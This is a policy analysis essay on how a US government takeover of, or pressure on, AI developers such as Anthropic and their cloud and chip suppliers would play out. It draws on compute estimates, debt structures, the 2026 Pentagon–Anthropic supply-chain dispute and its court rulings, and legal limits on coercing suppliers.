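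A federal takeover could be less disruptive than Amazon's October 2025 outage in some ways and more disruptive in others. Federal officials would have no reason to touch the address system that failed, so they might cause no outage at all. But Amazon's engineers were free to do whatever would restore service fastest, while during a takeover they might have to wait for lawyers or have orders to cut off a particular customer. The outage also lasted less than a day, so customers could wait it out. Faced with months of federal control, many would move their systems elsewhere, and a hospital would want to know who could now read its records.

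### Whose computing would the government displace?

If the government took over Anthropic and kept using the same machines for the same work, it would not displace any other data center customers. They would lose computing capacity only if the government wanted more than Anthropic had.

The government could take a good deal of computing that the five leading AI developers don't use. They probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves about 10 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's middle estimates. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 6 million were left.

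| What the government might want | H100-equivalents | Share of the 10 million | Share of the 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large defense order | 100,000 | 1% | 2% |
| A replacement for Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Enough to double Anthropic's 2025 fleet | 1.19 million | 12% | 20% |

These shares understate the problem. The remainder includes machines in China and other countries where the US government could not easily enforce an order. A large training run also needs many similar chips close together, so the government could not take a few from every customer. It would probably take whole blocks of chips from a small number of them.

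Which customers were affected would depend on the provider. Epoch AI thinks the remaining compute goes to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and fields such as image generation, biology and robotics. A large part also runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Google or Meta could give up some of those chips first, which would make recommendations slightly worse and reduce the companies' advertising income. An order for a large block of CoreWeave's chips would probably take them from paying customers.

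Customers who lost computing capacity in a takeover would struggle to replace it. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. A biology startup, for example, would have to outbid other buyers or wait.

The government could also displace people indirectly by taking machines that serve Claude's users. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Serving customers therefore took about 20 percent of the total. The same share of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those customers moved to OpenAI and Google, the two companies would need roughly that much extra capacity at short notice. The figure is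 probably higher now because Anthropic has grown, although a rival's model might need more or less computing for the same work.

A later takeover would involve a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI doesn't expect growth like that to last without an economic transformation. If it did last, a government that seized both developers' machines would hold most of the world's AI computing.

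### How a missed payment would spread

A developer under federal control might stop paying its suppliers because officials told it to, or because its customers had left. Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, so those contracts equaled about two months of sales at that pace.

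Anthropic has enough cash to pay its suppliers for about a year, so if it missed a payment before then, the government would probably have chosen to withhold it. Amazon and Google could survive a missed payment, but CoreWeave and Oracle, which both supply OpenAI, are more vulnerable.

CoreWeave often sets up a separate company to borrow for a single customer's contract. The new company buys the chips and pledges them to the lenders. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from seven loan agreements that the customer's payments go into an account for that deal and repay its loan first. CoreWeave gets what is left.

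Banks began selling CoreWeave's newest loan, a $4.3 billion loan secured by chips that will serve Meta in Dalton, Georgia, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. The loan should get an investment-grade rating because lenders are relying on payments from Meta, even though all three main agencies rate CoreWeave itself as junk.

Suppose OpenAI stopped paying under a similar deal. Under one loan that Cape Fear Advisors examined, the repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer's contract weakens. The deal's account would run short, and the lenders could eventually claim the chips. CoreWeave would also lose the surplus it uses to pay its other debts, including its bonds and credit from equipment suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43 to 62 percent of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the deal loans.

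The separate companies would contain only part of the loss. At the end of September, CoreWeave had $41.6 billion in recourse debt and only $5.2 billion in non-recourse debt, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). If the collateral for recourse debt doesn't cover the debt, lenders can pursue the borrower or guarantor for the rest.

CoreWeave has little room to absorb a shock. Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* puts its third-quarter operating profit at $207 million and its net interest cost at $846 million. Nearly $11 billion of its debt is due in 2027. On November 25, the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. *KI-Schulden* (2026) gives 68 percent for the same day and warns that a few trades can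 move this market. Such figures also tend to overstate the chance of default, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking on the risk.

CoreWeave could plausibly survive the loss of OpenAI. At the end of September, it was meeting all its lenders' financial requirements and had contracts for $132.5 billion of future revenue, provided it delivers the service. OpenAI's contracts, worth about $22 billion when signed, are at most a sixth of that. Deutsche Bank estimated that about two-thirds of the contracted revenue comes from financially strong customers such as Microsoft and Meta, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*.

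Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's excess capacity through April 2032. That would help CoreWeave if OpenAI left and its machines sat idle. It might not help if federal managers kept OpenAI on the machines without paying, because CoreWeave would have no excess capacity to sell.

Oracle depends on OpenAI for a much larger contract, worth $300 billion over five years. The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that Oracle owed $125.34 billion in notes and other borrowings on August 31, nearly twice its revenue for its last financial year. S&P rates it one step above junk. Its borrowing costs are also rising. Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle* reports that Oracle sold bonds due in 2029 at a yield of 4.6 percent in February and 7 percent in November, although part of that increase reflects higher yields on government debt.

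In November Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. That funding lets Oracle build what it has promised but does little to protect it if OpenAI stops paying. If the lost income led to another downgrade, investors restricted to investment-grade debt might have to sell their Oracle bonds, and Oracle would pay even more to borrow.

Chip suppliers would suffer next. If CoreWeave and Oracle could not borrow, they would order fewer chips, and Nvidia could lose sales as well as money it had invested in CoreWeave.

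### The IMF's warning about linked investments

The International Monetary Fund examined this kind of dependence in October 2026 by looking at 14 deals since 2023 in which companies invested in AI businesses that also promised to buy from them, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026). The deals involved about $300 billion in equity, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in future purchases. These sums measure different things and can't meaningfully be added together. Most of the money and promises involved a handful of recipients, very likely including OpenAI and Anthropic, given the size of their commitments.

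The IMF calls it "wrong-way risk" when an investor's losses tend to happen together. Amazon, for example, owns about 9 percent of Anthropic and expects at least $110 billion in payments from it. If a takeover made Anthropic stop paying, Amazon would lose expected cloud revenue just as its stake in Anthropic fell in value.

Amazon could bear that. The IMF found that the investors in these deals were generally financially sound, and was more concerned about the effect on markets as a whole. In one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers global GDP by as much as 0.4 percent by 2028. A takeover of one developer should do less damage, unless investors concluded that the government would take over other companies next.

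Banks would "remain broadly resilient" to an energy shock, higher inflation and an AI-driven fall in markets, according to an IMF stress test reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. But banks with more than a fifth of global banking assets would probably fall below regulatory capital limits after such stress, according to Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets*. Investment funds that lend directly to companies could add to the strain, because some have promised borrowers cash on demand, and those borrowers might all ask for it in a crisis.

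Lenders could also reduce lending before anyone missed a payment. The Business Times reports that new American restrictions on chip access put billions of dollars of loans to Chinese companies on hold in November. A takeover of OpenAI could have a similar effect on lending to its suppliers. This would affect CoreWeave quickly, because it expects loans to cover 70 to 100 percent of each deal's equipment cost. CoreWeave was also counting on about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over three months, but a customer newly under federal control might not be allowed to pay in advance.

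### Could a takeover leave everything running?

The steel seizure caused little disruption at first, because managers stayed, payments continued and the mills kept running. A takeover of Anthropic or a data center on the same terms could avoid most of the harm described here. Amazon's technicians would still maintain the machines, customers would still be able to use Claude, and lenders would still receive payments.

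The providers' engineers would have to stay and be free to act quickly. During the 2025 outage, Amazon's engineers had to devise a repair as they went, and federal managers could hardly have done it. Officials would also have to leave alone the machines other customers use and the software that controls the region.

Suppliers would need full payment on the usual dates, and CoreWeave would need some of its payment to go into the accounts that its lenders rely on. Even then, the loan agreements might treat federal control of a customer as a default. Lenders can waive such terms, but that takes negotiation, so the government might need to guarantee the payments publicly on the first day. It would need legal authority for the guarantee, and Congress might have to provide the money.

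Anthropic would also need its customers to stay, and unlike steel buyers in 1952, they could easily go elsewhere. The longer federal control lasted, the more customers would leave, and the less money Anthropic would have to pay its suppliers.

Truman wanted the steel mills to keep operating as they were, so leaving everything in place suited him. The same approach would suit a government that wanted to keep Claude running or copy its weights. A government that wanted to halt training could also keep paying for the idle machines, which would be expensive but protect the lenders. If it wanted much more computing, it would have to take some from other users. If it wanted to deny Claude to everyone else, it would cut off the customers whose payments fund the machines. Once Anthropic's cash ran out, either taxpayers would have to pay or the suppliers and their lenders would take the loss.

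## Can the government control a developer through its suppliers without seizing anything?

A government that wanted to avoid the burdens of a takeover could pressure a developer's suppliers instead, without seizing anyone's property. A developer that rents its computers is harder to seize because the machines belong to other companies, but it may also be easier to control. Anthropic can't operate without Amazon, Google and a few other suppliers, and those companies want things from Washington, including contracts, export licenses and lenient regulators.

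Pressuring a supplier requires much less legal authority than a seizure. Amazon's standard terms let it drop a customer at a government's request, so an official would not need a court order under those terms, though Anthropic's own contract may protect it better. A supplier could also help the government by delivering new machines late, and the developer would struggle to prove that the delay was political.

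Amazon faced a small version of this in December 2010, when it was hosting WikiLeaks, which had just begun publishing American diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon to ask about the site, and Amazon removed it within about a day. The company denied acting because of the inquiry and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. WikiLeaks soon found another host, but a company that needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips would find that much harder than a website did.

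Federal contracts alone may not give the government much leverage. When the Pentagon awarded its shared cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, it capped the total at $9 billion. Anthropic has promised Amazon alone at least $110 billion over ten years. If an official made Amazon choose between the Pentagon contract and Anthropic, Amazon might choose Anthropic. The threat would be more serious if it also covered other agencies' contracts, antitrust cases and permits for power plants.

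### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The best test so far is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a copy once the Pentagon had installed it.

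On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its usage restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as essential, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

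Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if the company was unhelpful during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it punishes a company by forbidding others to deal with it.

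Taken literally, Hegseth's statement covered Amazon and Google, which owned most of the machines Anthropic was using. They would have had to stop renting those machines to Anthropic, and they and Microsoft would have had to stop selling Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic would then lose the compute it needs to operate. They saw this as the start of a partial nationalization of the AI industry, in which the government takes the technology or, if it can't, destroys the company as a warning to others.

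A literal boycott would also have hurt the Pentagon. Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months, and the department used Claude through other companies' platforms. Those companies could hardly have provided Claude without doing business with Anthropic.

### What the statutes allowed

Hegseth's statement went well beyond the formal notices that Anthropic received on March 4. The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, which let officials exclude risky suppliers from government purchases. Under the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Pentagon can exclude a company from supplying technology for sensitive national security systems. It can also tell a contractor not to use that company as a subcontractor on such a system. The statute does not let the Pentagon decide whom Amazon may serve in the rest of its business.

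The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines risk more broadly and usually requires the government to give the company notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth skipped that step by finding an urgent national security need, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon then told its contractors not to use Claude in their work for the department. That instruction covers Amazon's work for the Pentagon, but not the cloud computing Amazon provides to Anthropic.

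In 2018 Congress passed a law that, since August 2020, has barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as a substantial part of any system. Congress could pass a similar law against companies that rent machines to a particular AI developer. Cloud companies would then have to choose between that developer and all their federal business. The president could not impose this choice without Congress.

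### What the suppliers did

Microsoft's lawyers read the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Amazon reached the same view within days. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists the products through which customers could still use Claude, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In March, Microsoft also filed a brief in a California court supporting Anthropic's request to temporarily block the designation. Spokespeople for all three companies reassured customers, and Amazon helped its defense customers switch to other models on its cloud.

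The cloud companies also appear to have kept renting machines to Anthropic. Anthropic's current agreement with Amazon runs from May 2026, and that month SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon, began renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. These deals are weaker evidence of defiance than they seem, because a court had already blocked Hegseth's directive. But the directive stood for almost four weeks before the court blocked it, and the cloud companies used that time to find a lawful way to keep Anthropic as a customer.

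The pressure did more damage through Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. But its revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half of the year. The injunction explains some of that growth, so the figures don't show how Anthropic would have coped with a boycott that the courts allowed.

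### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The designation also failed under section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Most important for compute, she held that the secondary boycott exceeded Hegseth's authority.

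Lin gave particular weight to the government's own conduct, which made it hard for her to believe that officials feared sabotage. On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

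The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

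Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that section 4713 covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the refusals would extend to tasks the military needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since her case involved a different statute. But his court rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted on largely the same events. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

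| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can restrict | Supplies for sensitive national security systems | Use of the company's products in Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work |
| Ruling | Judge Lin struck the designation down on August 27 | The D.C. appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 |
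| Could it stop Amazon from renting machines to Anthropic? | No | No |

The government's supporters think Lin gave too little weight to a real military problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the Pentagon can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it doesn't explain why a defense contractor should have to stop selling Anthropic the computing it uses for its civilian business.

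On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. court to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision. Meanwhile, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises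 contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding in their defense work.

If the September ruling stands, it could give the government more leverage over cloud companies. Section 4713 covers any supplier of information technology, and Amazon's terms also limit what customers may do and let Amazon suspend them. An official could threaten to designate Amazon itself, and losing Pentagon business is a penalty the statute does allow. But the Pentagon would be putting its own cloud services at risk, and it would have to claim that terms it had accepted for years had become a danger.

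### Using cloud companies as regulators

Hegseth tried to use suppliers to punish one company. Some researchers have proposed a more orderly role for them, in which cloud providers would help enforce published rules that apply to every developer. Heim and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for this in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They describe four jobs that a compute provider could do for a regulator:

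- Securing means protecting model weights and data centers from theft and attack.
- Keeping records means knowing who the large customers are and how much computing they use.
- Verifying means checking what a customer has told the regulator, for example about the size of a training run.
- Enforcing means restricting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules.

A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's files. It already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Patterns in network traffic and power use can also help show whether the chips are training a model or answering requests.

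A cloud provider could tell roughly when a customer was approaching 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a large job might achieve 40 percent of that speed. A customer using 100,000 H100s would therefore perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in 29 days. A developer that split its work among several providers would be harder to track, unless the providers or the regulator combined their records.

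Very little of this became law. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirements, in January 2025. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have covered part of the record-keeping by requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. It would also have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and allowed Commerce to restrict or ban some foreign accounts.

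Biden left office without finishing that rule. Commerce could still complete it, because the proposal was partly based on Trump's 2021 order, which survived the revocation, but the rule appears to remain a proposal. It was never meant to control American developers. It would have required Amazon only to establish that Anthropic was an American customer.

California came closer to making cloud companies enforcers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a very powerful model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the AI safety law he signed a year later puts its duties on developers, not cloud providers.

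Without such laws, suppliers act as informal watchdogs, as Amazon reportedly did in the dispute over Fable 5. In 2026, neither Amazon nor Anthropic had the protection of the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose. Under that scheme, Amazon would have known when it had to report a problem, and Anthropic would have known what could make it lose access.

### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke argued that the government would probably never need to seize an AI developer. They expected the government to increase its control gradually as national security worries grew, by choosing and combining lesser measures. Full nationalization would be a last resort, and it would become hard to tell whether a developer was being regulated or nationalized.

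Events in 2026 support the first half of the argument, since the government obtained considerable access to an AI developer's work without seizing anything. Within about a week, it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, designated it twice and tried to cut it off from every defense contractor. In June, Trump talked about taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic also briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company and helped national security customers at no cost.

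But the measures did not give the government control of Anthropic, which never agreed to drop its two restrictions. The Pentagon's threats relied on contradictory claims about Claude, and Lin used that contradiction against the Pentagon. While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other parts of the government were arranging to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying it. Separate measures may reinforce one another when a single official directs them, but in 2026 they often interfered with each other.

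Ownership stakes would also give the government less control than the headlines suggested. The closest precedent is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump demanded its chief executive's resignation, the government agreed to take almost 10 percent of the company. It got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most questions. A similar stake in Amazon or Anthropic would make the government an influential shareholder but not let it decide which customers get machines.

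The most striking case is Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of these suppliers rent out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports about his private life raised national security questions. Days later, the board said it didn't plan to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance wanted him reinstated, and on November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

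The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia's board. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* and Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* describe how this would have worked. The government can't use the act to appoint a chief executive, but it could make Nvidia devote more production to military orders, leaving less to sell at a profit, until the board gave in.

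A Pentagon official told reporters that the conversations "never happened", according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. The published accounts all trace back to the Post and its anonymous sources. They leave open whether the idea reached Trump, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told the Post that the act would not support burdening Nvidia with contracts for this purpose, and that export controls would work better. The report is a credible sign of what officials might consider, but weak evidence of what they did.

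The open pressure is better established. Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to Nvidia's board, and Nvidia confirmed that the board had received input from senior levels of the government. The board reversed itself in eleven days without any published order. This case may overstate how effective supplier pressure is, because Nvidia's shareholders had their own reasons to want Huang back, since markets had fallen after he left. Asking a company to rehire its founder is also a much smaller request than asking Amazon to give up its contract with Anthropic.

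### When pressure on a supplier is unconstitutional

The Supreme Court set the main legal limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York, urged them to reconsider doing business with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook violations of insurance law if it stopped covering gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce a third party to punish or suppress the group's speech.

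A lower-court case is even more like a cloud provider cutting off a developer. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. Both stopped within days. A federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop threatening the card companies, even though neither company had complained. Anthropic could bring a similar case if an official persuaded Google to suspend its cloud service, whether or not Google wanted to challenge the official.

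Lin cited *Vullo* in August, when the government argued that its dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, not speech. Public threats made that case easier to prove, but a phone call would leave much less evidence. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away people who blamed federal officials when social media companies removed posts, because they could not show that the officials' pressure had caused the removals. A cloud provider could create the same doubt by pointing to its own terms of service, as Amazon did when it dropped WikiLeaks.

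The rule also protects only speech. If officials asked Oracle to halt a training run at Abilene because they thought the model was dangerous, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the officials were punishing its opinions. It would need to show that the safety concern was a pretext.

Courts can act quickly in an obvious case, but perhaps not quickly enough. Lin blocked Hegseth's directive 27 days after he announced it. If Amazon and Google had obeyed it literally, Anthropic would have gone almost four weeks with few machines. Winning damages later would also be hard. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that the NRA could not recover damages from Vullo personally, because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

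### Why suppliers might resist

Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so cutting off Anthropic's computing would reduce the value of Amazon's stake as well as its future sales. SpaceX is easier to pressure in some ways, because it has no such stake, will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice, and depends heavily on government launches. But Anthropic probably provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX might still agree to cut Anthropic off if it wanted the chips for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's.

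Suppliers also have a common interest in resisting, because the first company to obey makes the next demand more likely. Four trade groups whose members include cloud companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Microsoft also filed a brief. But filing a brief is an easy way to resist, and it is weak evidence of what a company would do if the president called its chief executive.

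Spreading work over several suppliers protects a developer better against being shut down than against being slowed. Serving customers takes about a fifth of Anthropic's compute spending, so if officials persuaded suppliers with three-quarters of its machines to withdraw, Anthropic could in principle keep Claude running for existing customers on the rest, though its research would nearly stop. Officials might be able to delay the next model by persuading one or two large suppliers, but they would have to persuade almost every supplier, including those that host Claude for their own customers, to shut it down completely.

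### What pressure can't obtain

Pressure on suppliers works best for stopping training. It helps somewhat in denying a model to others, but is much less useful for getting one. Amazon's standard terms let it drop a customer when officials ask, but don't let it disclose what the customer stores there unless the law or a binding order requires it. A provider that handed over Anthropic's weights on an informal request would break its contract and alarm other customers that store secrets on its machines.

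Officials could threaten to cut off a developer's cloud computing unless it cooperated. In his ultimatum, Hegseth threatened to separate Anthropic from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, though he did not name Amazon or Google, and Anthropic still refused. A company with less cash or only one supplier might give in. Even then, officials would find it hard to carry out the threat without losing what the government wanted, because a developer without computing power can't train its next model.

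The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. But Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. If the suppliers had obeyed Hegseth's statement and kept obeying it, the Pentagon could have gone on using the Claude it had, but rivals' models would have improved while Anthropic had almost no computing power to train a successor.
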